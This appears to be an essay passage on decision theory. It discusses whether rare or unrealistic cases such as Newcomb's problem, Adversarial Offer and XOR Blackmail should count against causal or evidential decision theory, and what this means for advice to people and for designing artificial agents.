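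How often a case arises matters more on Greene's account of rationality, which says that rational decisions are those that reliably produce what the agent values, given what she believes. Greene predicts that people will gradually adopt more reliable rules, because those who follow worse ones will suffer for it. A mistake that costs someone a tenth of a cent in a lifetime would put hardly any pressure on people to change, so a rule's rare failures could persist for a very long time.

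Unrealistic cases may also help us understand realistic ones, by exaggerating something that ordinary decisions contain in a weaker form. Suppose an act costs c, and choosing it is a sign, but not a cause, that you will get a benefit worth V. Let d be the difference that the act makes to the probability of the benefit. EDT recommends the act, and CDT doesn't, when

d × V > c

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, taking only one box is evidence that raises the probability of getting $1 million from 10% to 90%. EDT values that increase at $800,000, which is 800 times the $1,000 you give up. In an everyday decision, the same kind of evidence might raise the probability of a good outcome by only one percentage point, and the outcome might be worth only 20 times what you give up. The evidence is then too weak to affect the choice, and EDT agrees with CDT. The question of how to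 treat such evidence carries over to ordinary decisions, but whether the answer affects what you should do depends on these probabilities and payoffs.

Voting is a good example. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead asks how many votes his candidate gains when he votes, if the answer isn't one. Abram Demski replies that it depends on how far Beckstead's decision correlates with other people's. If a candidate has a million supporters, and your voting makes you 0.01 percentage points more confident that each of them will vote, you should expect 100 extra votes. But Demski adds that someone who votes because of this argument resembles very few other voters. If only 100 people think like that, then even if your confidence that each of them will vote rises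 by one percentage point, you should expect only one extra vote.

A reader of jaek's post defends unrealistic cases with an analogy from algebra. The general formula for solving cubic equations can pass through the square roots of negative numbers even when the answer is an ordinary number. For the equation x³ = 15x + 4, it gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121) = (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1) = 4

Someone who refused to consider √−1 because no length or weight could equal it would find the equation much harder to solve. Similarly, it might be easier to work out a decision theory for cases without mind reading if we first study cases with it. The analogy is a good reason to study strange cases, but it is imperfect. We can check that 4 solves the equation by substituting it in, whereas decision theorists have no such way to check an answer to Newcomb's problem.

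### When somebody profits from the mistake

The deflationary argument assumes that how often a case occurs doesn't depend on which decision theory people follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if followers of a theory will give away money in some situation, other people have a reason to put them in it.

Newcomb's problem creates no such incentive, because the predictor pays for the prizes and can't make a profit by charging for entry. In Adversarial Offer, the seller makes an average of 25 cents per sale. Someone who accepted one such offer a day would lose about $91 a year, more than 100,000 times the lifetime cost calculated earlier for Newcomb's problem.

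Whether anyone would bother to make the offer depends on how many people would accept it. If one person in 100 strictly follows CDT and everyone else declines, the seller has to approach 100 people to earn 25 cents. A market stall would fail at that rate, though a program that sends messages automatically might not. If the seller charges $1,000 a box and offers a $3,000 prize, she earns $250 per sale, or $2.50 per person approached, assuming the buyer is indifferent to risk, as Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate. Looking for buyers becomes more profitable as more people adopt CDT.

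Experience may not protect the buyer in Adversarial Offer, because he already knows how accurate the seller is and CDT still tells him to buy. A reader of jaek's post warns that someone who assumes mind reading is impossible can be exploited forever by a real mind reader, whereas someone who gives it a small probability will eventually learn. But more evidence of the seller's accuracy won't help this buyer unless he also changes how he chooses. He can avoid her, and CDT will recommend this if it costs less than he expects to lose. For the same reason, he would pay her 20 cents to cancel the offer, so she can earn money without selling a box.

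The seller does need her customers' trust. Let t be the buyer's probability that she is a cheat who leaves both boxes empty. If she is honest, at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3, so CDT is sure to recommend a purchase only if

(1 − t) × 0.5 × $3 > $1, so t < 1/3

If imitators started selling empty boxes, buyers who followed CDT might soon stop buying. The incentive to create the situation is real, but it also attracts frauds, who make such offers harder to believe.

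CDT isn't the only theory with this weakness. In XOR Blackmail, the sender collects $1,000 from every homeowner who follows EDT and has no termites. If 1% of houses have termites, she earns an average of $990 per homeowner, less the cost of inspecting the house and predicting the reply. The incentive is missing from several other well-known cases:

| Case | Theory it counts against | Who profits if the agent follows the theory? |
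|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT | Nobody, since the predictor pays out either way |
| Adversarial Offer | CDT | The seller, by 25 cents on average |
| XOR Blackmail | EDT | The sender, by up to $1,000 |
| Smoking lesion | EDT | Nobody |
| Bomb | FDT | Nobody, since the predictor is dead |

The deflationary argument is therefore much stronger for some cases than for others. Someone who follows EDT can reasonably ignore the smoking lesion problem if no such lesion exists, but has less reason to ignore problems involving blackmailers.

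### Testing a car under water

A defender of CDT can also say that the theory was never meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone tested a car by driving it under water, a test that even an excellent car could fail.

"Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" offers little argument against the reply that CDT needn't handle cases with a predictor, but suggests that most decision theorists would dislike it. Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the merits of CDT. If defenders of CDT exclude every case with a predictor, they can no longer use Newcomb's problem against EDT, and would have to rely on cases such as the smoking lesion, where defenders of EDT can often use the tickle defence.

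People also need a rule for the situations that CDT excludes. A buyer who knows that CDT doesn't cover Adversarial Offer still has to decide whether to hand over his dollar, and any rule he uses to decide to keep it is serving as a decision theory. He also needs to recognise when CDT doesn't apply. The boundary is unclear because predictors range from infallible to slightly better than chance, and people make rough predictions about each other all the time.

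Supporters of one-boxing also limit the scope of their theories by setting aside problems that reward people for how they decide. In a passage quoted in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Rachel, who takes both boxes, envies the one-boxer Irene "her choice, and only her choice". jaek goes further and doubts that a problem is fair if other agents can read an agent's source code or run copies of it. This standard would exclude many of the cases that FDT handles well.

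We can more easily justify excluding cases that reward agents for using a particular decision procedure than cases that involve predictors. Rewards for a procedure can make any theory lose, while a rule against predictors would excuse causal decision theory from losses that other theories avoid.

### Defining, advising and building

How much these exclusions matter depends on what we want a theory for. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by Bermúdez, Buchak (2009) notes that people use decision theory to guide their own choices, to assess other people's, and to predict and explain what people do. Engineers who build artificial agents can also use it to specify how those agents will choose.

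These uses call for different standards of success. Suppose a simple rule saves its user $1,000 worth of effort over a lifetime, but loses her $1 million in a case that one person in 10,000 meets by chance. The rule leaves its users $900 better off on average, but leaves anyone who meets the bad case $999,000 worse off. If somebody can create the bad case for more than one user in 1,000, the rule also loses money on average.

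A single clear failure refutes a definition of rationality, even if the agent loses only a cent, so it doesn't matter how well the definition does on average. The case has to be coherent, and the agent has to have definite beliefs about it. The case doesn't have to be common, and it has to be feasible only if the definition is limited to what could really happen.

*Decision Theory FAQ* distinguishes normative decision theory from prescriptive decision theory, which studies how imperfect agents can choose better and is the kind that applies to advice for people. For example, people often continue a failing project because of the money they have already spent, and training in basic economics makes this mistake less common. Most people would gain far more from such training than from learning what to do about Newcomb's predictor. We should therefore judge advice mainly by its average performance,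 weighted by what is at stake, so the most important kind of realism in an example is how often the situation occurs.

Good advice also has to suit people who can't follow the ideal theory perfectly. In the exchange about voting, Scott Garrabrant tentatively suggests that a form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but that the results may be catastrophic if a real agent pretends to be one. Demski thinks this apparent paradox should disappear under a better concept of rationality, one that gives sound advice to agents with limited knowledge and computing power.

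An adviser might also recommend hedging between theories. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* suggests that even modest confidence in a theory that recommends one box could justify taking one, because so much more money is at stake if that theory is right. Let q be your confidence in EDT, with the rest in CDT, and suppose you can compare the theories' stakes in dollars. One box is better when

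q × $799,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000, so q > 1/800

The same method gives poor protection against the seller in Adversarial Offer. CDT values a box at 50 cents or more above its price, while EDT expects a loss of 25 cents, so you would walk away only if you were more than two-thirds confident in EDT. Someone equally confident in both theories would buy a box and lose money on average. A simpler rule is not to buy boxes from strangers who claim to predict your choices. Credibility matters here, because most people who make such claims are probably mistaken or lying. jaek similarly doubts that anyone in the real world would use an accurate predictor against a human, and so would take both boxes.

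jaek thinks an artificial agent is in another position, since its creators may hold copies of it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, likewise thinks that the differences between theories probably don't matter in most situations but that AI may expose them more often, partly because successful software normally exists in many copies. Copies also multiply mistakes. If a million copies of a shopping program each accepted one Adversarial Offer a day, their owners would lose an average of $250,000 a day.

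For this use, worst-case performance matters a lot, and feasibility is the most important kind of realism. A designer can't protect a program against every conceivable case, because any theory loses in some of them. But if a situation is feasible and someone would profit from it, the designer shouldn't dismiss it just because it is rare today.

Oesterheld notes that even if we knew which theory was right for ourselves, we might want to build a different one into a machine. The theory a designer puts into a program also may not determine what the program does. Suppose a program that follows CDT faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and its only goal is a high score from an overseer who estimates money as EDT would. If the overseer can see the winnings, the score is the amount won, and the program takes both boxes. If the overseer sees only which boxes the program took, taking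 one box scores $900,000 and taking both scores $101,000. Taking one box now causes a higher score, so the program does that, as EDT recommends.

An artificial agent also doesn't have to be free of flaws from the start if it can repair itself before anyone exploits them. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post *On the purposes of decision theory research*, a reader imagines an AI that is open to exploitation now but will fix the problem within 100 years. The reader would still like a way to verify that an AI has no such flaws. Dai answers that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any proposed definition might itself be flawed. However long researchers search, they can't rule out a case they haven't thought of.
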